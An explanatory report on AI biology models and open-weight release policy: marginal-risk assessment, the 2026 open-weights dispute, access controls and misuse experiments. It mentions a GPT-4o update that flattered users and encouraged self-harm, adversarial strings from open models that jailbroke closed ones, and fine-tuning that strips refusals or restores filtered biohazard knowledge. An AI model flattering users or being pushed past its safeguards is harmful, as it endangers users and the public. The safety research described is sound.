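Laboratories classify variants under guidelines from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. Experts combine evidence such as the patient's symptoms, how common the variant is in the population, whether affected relatives also have it and how the protein behaves in experiments. A computational prediction can be used as evidence that a variant is harmful or harmless, but it isn't enough for a diagnosis on its own.

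Suppose a patient has 100 candidate variants, one of which causes the disease. With the cut-off of −7.5, ESM1b has an 81% chance of flagging that variant, but it will also flag about 18 of the 99 harmless ones. A stricter cut-off that wrongly flags only 5% of benign variants reduces the false positives to about five and the chance of flagging the cause to 60%. Either list is much shorter than the original and saves the doctor time, but most of the variants on it are harmless.

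Experts also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. REVEL, a widely used tool, combines the scores of several others, many of which rely on how well evolution has conserved a position. *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* therefore warns against treating it as fully independent of other computational evidence, since tools that agree may be drawing on the same evolutionary data. AlphaMissense has already learned from population frequency data, so its score and a variant's frequency are not fully independent either.

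Brandes and colleagues estimated from the distribution of ESM1b's scores that about 42% of the uncertain missense variants in ClinVar are pathogenic. The estimate doesn't identify the pathogenic variants, but the individual scores can help a laboratory decide which variants to test first. According to BIST, popEVE's developers stress that doctors must also use medical histories and symptoms, and that the model covers only genetic changes that alter proteins.

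### Other uses

The same models have uses beyond interpreting variants. Protein language models help predict structure, and engineers use their scores to choose mutations that might improve a protein, as in *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering*. DNA language models can label the parts of a newly sequenced genome and generate new regulatory sequences, such as ones that turn a gene on only in certain cells, according to *The DNA dialect*. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers gave Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, the DNA that normally surrounds genes with a known function and had it generate new genes to fit. This works because bacteria tend to keep genes with related functions close together.

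## The marginal-risk method for judging open release

Under the marginal-risk method, an assessor estimates how much harm a model's release would add beyond what people can already do. A model that designs useful genes or finds flaws in software might also help someone who wants to do harm. That alone is a poor reason to withhold its weights, because the person may be able to do the same harm with a search engine or a model that is already public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus in favour of this approach, and the US Commerce Department used it in its 2024 report on open weights. People who accept the principle still disagree about what to compare a release with.

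### The six steps, applied to phishing

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts its six steps from threat modelling in computer security. Several of its 25 authors work for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. The steps are easiest to follow with one threat in mind, such as phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into revealing passwords or paying money.

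An assessor first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here the threat is a small gang that uses a language model to tailor emails to each recipient. An intelligence service would need a separate analysis, because it can already pay skilled writers.

The second step is to establish the existing risk, meaning how much damage phishing would do without open models. The third is to examine existing defences. Email services filter suspicious messages, for instance, and Kapoor and colleagues note that such filters work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

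In the fourth step, the assessor looks for evidence of marginal risk by comparing the harm with and without the open model. The case without it may be a world with no AI, or one in which the gang uses a closed model. The invented figures below assume that 5% of the emails that reach an inbox trick the recipient.

| What the gang uses | Emails a month | Victims if filters block 90% | Victims if filters block 98% |
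|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| A closed model | 10,000 | 50 | 10 |
| An open model | 12,000 | 60 | 12 |

With the weaker filters, the open model adds 55 victims a month compared with no AI, but only 10 compared with a closed model.

The fifth step is to judge how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk. If email companies improved their filters to block 98% of the gang's emails instead of 90%, the open model would add 11 victims compared with no AI and 2 compared with a closed model. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. The table assumes that the closed model's developer doesn't notice the gang. If the developer blocked the gang's accounts and the gang went back to writing by hand, all 55 extra victims would be due to the open release.

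### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked how well it covered the six steps. They judged six of the seven studies incomplete, with the largest gap in the fourth step.

| Kind of misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing | None | How open models would get past existing email protections |
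| Cyberattacks | None | Comparison with the internet or closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Whether cheaper content has any effect, and what it costs to spread |
| Biological weapons | None | Comparison with information on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Direct comparison with closed models |
| Sexual images made without consent | Partial | Comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
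| Child sexual abuse material | Full | – |

These results show how thin the evidence was in early 2024, not that the risks were low. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, and they included studies that did not set out to compare open models with anything else.

They also assessed two threats themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without consent, because people had already used fine-tuned open models to make such images of specific individuals and the models run on ordinary laptops. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no attackers who had succeeded with open models and defenders could use the same tools.

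The second finding assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Assessments of marginal risk go out of date as models and defences change, and Z.ai's decision in August 2026 to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability is a good reason to repeat the analysis.

### Small additions and moving baselines

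Using the method repeatedly can let risk grow unnoticed. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year, each new open model adds 0.2 percentage points, and developers may publish any model that adds less than 0.3 points to the current level. Every model would pass, but after five releases the chance would have doubled to 2% a year.

| Open releases so far | Chance per year | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
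|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 10 | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

Each release passes the marginal-risk test, yet after ten releases the yearly risk has tripled from 1% to 3%. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and Bengio and colleagues repeated the warning in the 2026 edition. A limit of one percentage point above the original level would have stopped the sixth release. The example assumes defences never improve. If better defences removed 0.15 points after each release, the yearly risk after ten would be 1.5%.

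The objection is about the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives human performance and the company's own previous model as other possible baselines.

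OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's open models did about as well. gpt-oss therefore added little compared with those open models, but it could add a lot compared with a world without AI, because the best models on the test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

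*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing a new model with every available model, because models with poor safeguards are already widespread. That goes too far. If ten equally dangerous models are public, withholding an eleventh prevents almost nothing, since people keep their copies of the other ten. Comparison with what attackers can already get is the right way to estimate what withholding a model would achieve. An assessor can also report a comparison with an earlier date, which is the right way to see whether the total risk has grown too large.

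Closed models count toward the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get dangerous help from them. Most criminals couldn't use Claude Mythos Preview, for example, so an open model with the same abilities would have added a great deal of risk. But a closed model that anyone can trick into helping is nearly as useful to an attacker as an open one, so Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe.

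Comparison with competitors also creates bad incentives. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that if companies also counted models they expect competitors to release, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

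A commenter under the blog post *Marginal risk is BS* imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With only two developers, it would be 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Each developer could therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, even though the three together make disaster almost certain.

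### Releases that nobody can reverse

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed case for caution. They accepted that open release had brought large net benefits so far, but argued that some highly capable models would soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

Seger and colleagues' argument depends on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. With ordinary software, it often helps defenders, because attackers would probably have found a flaw anyway, a patch usually fixes it, and automatic updates spread the patch. With AI models, developers often can't find the cause of a problem, and their fixes are imperfect. Users may also refuse a safety update because it could stop the model from doing something they want. Seger and colleagues therefore tentatively concluded that publication would favour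 attackers as models improved.

A comparison made on the day of release can also miss what people later do with the weights. They may discover new abilities months later, find cheaper ways to fine-tune the model, or connect it to other software. ChemCrow, for example, links a language model to 17 chemistry tools. Open weights can also make closed models less safe. In 2023, researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to develop strings of characters that made GPT-4, Bard and Claude obey harmful requests. Testing only the open models' own abilities would not have revealed that risk.

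Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning. They would therefore set the danger threshold for open models at a lower measured capability than for closed ones. They also want developers to retest models after any material change in training, tools or form of release.

Seger and colleagues' paper is one of the seven that Kapoor and colleagues scored. The criticism of its section on cyberattacks is fair, because the section gives no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident. But the paper is mainly about future models, which could not yet have caused incidents. Because nobody can reverse a release, uncertainty about such models is also a reason to wait. Waiting is most valuable when better evidence is likely to arrive soon, but nobody benefits from the weights in the meantime.

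### Benefits that the method leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues say that their six steps are not a complete way to decide on a release, because they include no method for weighing benefits against risks. The steps also don't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

Some benefits of open release reduce risk. Defenders can run a model on their own systems, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. Outside researchers can look for faults that the developer missed. Open models also let more people decide how a model should behave, a choice that otherwise belongs to a few companies. Kapoor and colleagues qualify each claim. Publishing the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine them, and some research also needs the training data. Open models may increase competition among companies that build AI products, but probably not among chipmakers.

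Seger and colleagues argue that developers can obtain many of these benefits with less risk, such as by giving vetted auditors access or paying the public to report problems. These substitutes are weaker in some respects, because a developer that chooses its own auditors can pick friendly ones, and OpenAI's early trial of such rewards drew more than 1,500 submissions but few new discoveries.

Defenders of open release also have to measure its benefits against the same baseline as its risks. If ten similar open models already exist, an eleventh adds little risk but also little benefit to competition, research or defence.

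### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models turned this argument into a public dispute. Technology companies replied on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (PPC Land, 2026) reported 77 signatories within three days. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Mistral. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) noted that OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign.

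The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue against banning them. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories want the government to fund shared resources, widen access to computing power and avoid premature restrictions. They would allow legal action against unlawful copying of closed models, but not broad limits on distillation.

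Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei's greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. Whether they publish the weights makes no difference to that danger. His second is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that don't reliably do what people intend. Here he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones. He proposes three measures:

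- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China
- stopping distillation on an industrial scale
- mandatory safety tests, before release, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition for some uses and give customers more control. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The letter is more cautious than this suggests, since the signatories write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But they state without qualification that open models strengthen defence, and Amodei's counterexample is serious. He worries that a capable model could help someone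 quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case.

Both sides have commercial interests, though these don't show whose predictions are right. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon earn money when people run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Anthropic's proposals on chips and distillation would also slow some of its competitors. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would have protected American AI companies but says this was never his goal.

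Amodei's testing proposal drew criticism too. The investor David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

### Thresholds set in advance

Mandatory tests are of limited use unless someone has decided which results should stop a release. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose categories of expected harm, each with a required response set beforehand. Deciding the responses in advance also makes it harder for a developer to reinterpret a worrying result after spending heavily on a model.

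Older industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which are a rough substitute for the likelihood and severity of harm.

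Better estimates are possible in principle. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how researchers can use historical rates, case studies and expert judgement to estimate what the risk would be without language models, then calculate how much the models add. But the historical record is of little help for catastrophes that have never happened.

Tse and colleagues combine thresholds with marginal risk. They would suspend any release that crosses a fixed "red line" and base the other checks on how a model compares with the best closed models, with lighter checks for models well below that level. This second part has the moving-baseline problem, because a model as strong as today's best would need only light checks once closed models had moved far enough ahead. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether cumulative progress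 should change the threshold. They would also consider how much harm a society can absorb, so better defences could justify releasing a model that was previously too dangerous to release.

### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Better evidence could settle only some of these disputes.

| Question | Type | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does an open model help attackers more than defenders? | Fact | Experiments and incident records for each threat |
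| Could attackers get the same help from closed models? | Fact | Tests of closed models' safeguards |
| How quickly will defences improve after a release? | Forecast | Records of how long patches and vaccines take |
| What chance of catastrophe is acceptable in return for the benefits? | Acceptable risk | A public decision |
| Who has to prove their case when evidence is weak? | Acceptable risk | A public decision |

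Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly about the first question, and the answer may differ between software and viruses. Amodei wants tests before release to settle it. Tests can measure what a model adds to an attacker's abilities, but two people who agree that a release would raise the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points can still disagree about whether to allow it.

The signatories and Amodei also disagree, less visibly, about the burden of proof. The signatories favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants checks before any harm has occurred. The signatories' standard is reasonable for phishing, because each loss is limited and email companies can improve their filters as they learn. It is much harder to defend for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because the first demonstrated harm could be enormous and the weights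 would already be public.

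## Release and safeguards of biological models

Developers publish the weights of most biological AI tools, as Bengio and colleagues report, and few add any safeguard. Most of these tools have no obvious use as weapons, and open weights let hospitals and universities run them on their own machines. The dispute is about the few that might help an attacker and whether any restriction on them would last.

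### How open the field is

*Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes Epoch AI's dataset of more than 360 biological models. Training compute and data grew quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly after that. The slowdown fits the finding that larger protein models stopped getting better at ranking mutations, though a shortage of money or data could also explain it. As of 1 June 2025, Epoch AI had compute estimates for only 147 of the 368 models in the dataset, so the compute trend leaves out more than half of them.

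Fewer than 3% of the 368 biological models in Epoch AI's dataset, or about ten, have any safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov count data filtering, risk evaluations, refusal of risky requests and limits on access as safeguards. The most capable models, such as EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, tend to have more of them. A model without safeguards isn't necessarily dangerous. One that sorts images of cells, for example, has little need for a filter. The count may also miss safeguards that developers never described. The dataset can't show what share of biological models is open, because Epoch AI had recorded a form of access for only 87 of them.

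The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) gives 1,131, while the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives 1,107. They assessed 57 of the most advanced tools for abilities that could help with misuse, and for how mature and available they were. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning a follow-up assessment is warranted. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

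Of the 57 tools, 47 (82.5%) had at least one open-source component, and 8 of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open. Comparing these figures can't show whether the riskier tools are less open, because a tool with public code and private weights counts towards the first figure but not the second. With only 13 Red tools, a few decisions by developers could also change the second figure considerably.

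The number of tools grew quickly even as growth in their size slowed, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Many need little computing power. Training DNABERT, a DNA language model from 2021, took about 25 days on eight gaming graphics cards. Epoch AI estimates the total at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, about 900 times less than its threshold for a large-scale model. A law that applied only to very large training runs would not cover such models, and Zakaria points out that export controls on chips may miss them too.

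### Four release decisions

ESM3, Evo 2, AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome are among the best-known biological models, and their developers gave outsiders different things.

| Model | First release | Later status | What outsiders can run themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 | 2024: weights of a small version, largest model withheld | January 2026: API, plus the small open version | The small version, for academic research |
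| Evo 2 | February 2025: weights, code and training data | 2026: still fully open | Everything |
| AlphaMissense | 2023: predictions, without the trained weights | Weights withheld | Nothing, but they can look up published scores |
| AlphaGenome | June 2025: API for non-commercial research | January 2026: weights released | The full model, for non-commercial use |

EvolutionaryScale has kept its split between a small open model and a larger closed one. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello (2026) describe access to ESM3 through an API and a smaller model, ESM3-open, for academic research. A university lab can fine-tune the smaller model and study its weights, but it must send its protein sequences to the company to use a larger one. A hospital that wanted to use ESM3 for routine diagnosis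 would probably fall outside the academic terms and need the API or a separate agreement.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published all of Evo 2 but trained it without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants, animals and people. Because the model is open, a hospital can run it without sending patient data to anyone. At 16 bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight version takes up 14 gigabytes and the 40-billion-weight version takes up 80, the entire memory of one H100. A university lab can also change the model or reuse the data. Arc Institute's 2026 update, *Evo 2*, describes a group that distilled the model into a compact version for studying how DNA folds, which needed 500 times less time and memory. Arc did not have to approve the project or know about it. Excluding the viruses matters little to a hospital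 interpreting human variants, but it makes Evo 2 a poor choice for a lab working on vaccines against human viruses.

Google DeepMind published AlphaMissense's predictions but didn't release the trained model. A hospital can download the predictions and look up a patient's variant on its own computers. A university lab can compare them with its own experiments, but it can't examine how the model reached them, get predictions for mutations that the published files don't cover, or fine-tune the model for a gene such as IRF6, where its predictions were poor. This arrangement provides most of the medical benefit without giving anyone a tool for judging mutations in other species. But it works only because developers can list every possible single amino acid substitution in human proteins. Nobody could publish predictions in advance for every DNA sequence that a researcher might give Evo 2.

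AlphaGenome is the only one of the four whose developer clearly changed how it released the model. For the first seven months, outsiders could use it only through an API, so a hospital had to send Google the variants it wanted to study. More than 3,000 scientists used the service, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026), and it handled about a million requests a day. At about 300 requests per scientist per day, most presumably came from automated analyses. Google DeepMind now offers the weights on Hugging Face, along with code to run them.

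AlphaGenome is open-weight, not open source as SiliconANGLE's headline says, because the release covers only non-commercial use. Academic groups can build the model into their existing software (Nordic Life Science, *Google DeepMind’s new AI reads DNA’s ‘dark genome’*), but a company that sells genetic tests would need other terms. Independent experts cited in the same article want careful validation across populations and diseases before doctors rely on the model.

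### Whether leaving out data works

Leaving data out of training is the main safeguard for an open biological model, because it is meant to remove an ability instead of blocking its use. In its own tests, Arc found that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and at related predictions. When its testers tried to generate proteins from disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random". The podcast page for The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* reports that the teams behind Evo and ESM both greatly reduced performance on dangerous tasks by leaving data out, while keeping the useful abilities.

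Those results apply to the models as their developers published them. In 2025 two research teams tested whether Evo 2's safeguard would survive further training. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* reports that further training restored abilities relevant to misuse "to some degree". On one prediction task the retrained model had an AUC of 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* is more critical, concluding that current filtering "may not be particularly effective". In some cases the excluded knowledge came back quickly, and some of it may have survived the filtering.

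Wei, Siegel and Henderson, two of whom were on the second team, write in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that Evo 2's abilities in this area are still too modest and unreliable for easy misuse. Its predictions of mutation effects had a correlation of only about 0.2 with measured effects, whereas good predictors reach 0.4 to 0.6 on other proteins. Both teams also mainly measured prediction, which is a long way from making anything. A safeguard can therefore fail completely without much danger if the ability it guards is weak, but the same failure would matter far more in a much better model.

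A later study of protein models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), similarly finds that filtering is moderately effective, and more so in larger models, but that its effects do not last through further training. The effects have lasted longer in text models, such as those that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance*. One likely reason is that living things share ancestry, so a model can still learn something about the removed data from the biological data that remain.

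Models can also design genetic sequences that work. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used genome language models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 (about 6%) worked. Arc hopes such viruses will one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections, while the host of RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) calls the result a "powerful warning sign". The experiment is strong evidence that current models can help experts design a small virus, in this case one with 11 genes, but the team still needed a laboratory to find the few designs that worked. It doesn't show that a model could do the same for viruses that infect people.

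### Limiting access to models

Carter and Butchello propose sorting biological tools into four risk levels and allowing full open release only at the lowest. At the other levels, users would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter checks for riskier tools. A developer that offers a tool through an API could use the checks for a lower level, because the developer can monitor requests and users cannot remove the safeguards. A tool that only scores human variants would presumably belong at or near the lowest level, so the scheme need not affect most hospital work.

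Biologists already accept similar rules elsewhere. Researchers usually have to meet strict criteria to see human genome data, and GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires users to provide an institutional email address and agree to its terms. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through an API, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. It also plans to give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to its specialised science models, according to *Silicon meets DNA* (Hindustan Times, November 2026).

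Carter and Butchello argue that an API can widen access, since a small lab doesn't need its own hardware. That is true for many users, but few academic developers can pay for the servers for years. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to provide cheap or free computing for developers who manage access properly. An API also brings back the problems of privacy and permanence that open weights solve for hospitals. Giving the weights to vetted users avoids both problems but depends on none of them sharing the file.

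### Limiting access to data

Withholding a model's weights achieves little if outsiders can rebuild the model. Carter and Butchello note that a competent user with enough computing power can do so from public code and training data, and many biological models are cheap to train. Filtering training data has a related weakness, because anyone who can download the excluded data can train the model on them. Some researchers therefore want to control the most sensitive data as well as the models.

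*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield and Berke, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. It assigns each type of pathogen data to a level according to how much the data would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities, suggests technical restrictions for each level, and sets out rules for newly created data. A companion proposal in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2026), calls on governments and funders to restrict only a narrow set of pathogen data. The Cognitive Revolution puts the restricted share at about 1% of all biological data. Approved researchers could still work with these data in secure computing environments, where they could run their code but not take a copy of the data.

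Developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Some voluntarily leave out viral data and have to guess where to draw the line. Pannu said "legitimate researchers should have access" to risky data, but she objects to posting them where nobody can track who downloads them.

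The same uncertainty affects the proposals. Yassif, of the NTI, supports tiered access but considers it an open question whether controlling data about human pathogens would be enough or other biological data would need controls too. The estimate of 1% is reassuring only if controlling the human-pathogen data alone works. Evo 2's partial recovery after further training is a reason to doubt that, since a model can learn something about excluded data from related data that remain public. Controls also can't affect data that people have already downloaded, which is why the *Science* paper concentrates on new data. This approach will help most if the data that would make models dangerous don't exist yet. Yassif expects much larger datasets in the coming years, so this may well be true, but nobody has shown it.

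Vetting could also exclude legitimate researchers. A scientist at a small institute in a poor country may find it harder to prove legitimacy than one at Oxford, even if both study the same local disease. The *Science* paper, in a passage quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), says that biosecurity concerns must not shut out researchers from less wealthy institutions or countries. Carter and Butchello make fair access one of their two main principles. Neither commitment guarantees a quick decision for someone without a well-known employer.

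The most specific objection comes from a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise admires the proposals. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The framework might have restricted much of the early research on how the virus behaves. The *Science* proposals would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and it might not yet have met.

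This objection is serious because the proposal covers new pathogen data, which include the most useful data about any new disease. Governments could reduce the delay by agreeing to open the data automatically when, for example, a health authority reports an unexplained outbreak, instead of waiting for a panel. But this would also open the data to everyone, including people who want to misuse them, while the disease was spreading.

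## Experiments that estimate misuse risk

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can partly measure how much the model would add to an attacker's abilities. Most of this work concerns biology. OpenAI altered its own open-weight model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute left hazardous text out of a model's training data and then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The research organisation Active Site gave novices access to a laboratory and compared those who had language models with those who had only the internet.

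### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker might alter it

Developers of open-weight models used to estimate misuse risk mainly by counting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the released version, not what an attacker could turn it into by fine-tuning.

A developer also can't correct a mistake after releasing a model's weights. In April 2025, outside testers found that an updated version of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI can't do this for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

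Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI made altered versions that were meant to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It did not publish these versions. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Altering the model cut refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without reducing its general abilities.

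They compared the altered models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A model weaker than o3 would presumably be below High too. The open-weight models served as a baseline for what attackers could already download.

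| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Level or slightly better on three, clearly better on one |
| Four biology tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Cybersecurity | Equal or worse | Not compared |

The altered biology model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out an attack in several steps, no model succeeded without hints.

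OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results as part of the decision to release the models, and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues considered the added risk small but not zero, and say their findings contributed to the decision to release.

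The comparison with other open-weight models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because OpenAI did not alter the others in the same way. But OpenAI may also have missed the most dangerous version of its own model. Its testers used fairly small training sets and simple software tools, and a later attacker may do better. Most of the tests also used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, and some results had margins of error of several points.

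The model was also close to the High level. In July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had treated its newer product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach that level if progress continues. They also warn that risk can build up gradually in a way that the marginal-risk method can miss.

OpenAI ran these tests on a model it wanted to release, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing a maliciously fine-tuned version before release.

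### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Researchers have tried to remove such knowledge after training, but Casper and colleagues report that even methods designed to resist tampering have withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights) in attacks by other teams. A developer can instead filter the training data, as the Arc Institute did for Evo 2.

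O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data, and for the others they filtered out documents about biology that could have both peaceful and harmful uses. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained several terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

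O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of relatively harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

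The filtered models showed much less knowledge than the unfiltered one, and they scored no better than chance on questions that did not let them compare the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects or in common-sense reasoning. They acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

The filtered models also resisted further training much better than earlier safeguards had. Their scores remained low through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to the removed subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on them. For comparison, the researchers also tested a safeguard applied after training, which the Wikipedia fine-tuning quickly undid.

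In absolute terms, this is still not much protection. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the original training data, and the fine-tuning took 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting suitable text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would require rarer expertise. Their view is plausible for practical knowledge that experts have never written down, but less so for anything in published papers.

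### Why a filtered model can still use hazardous text

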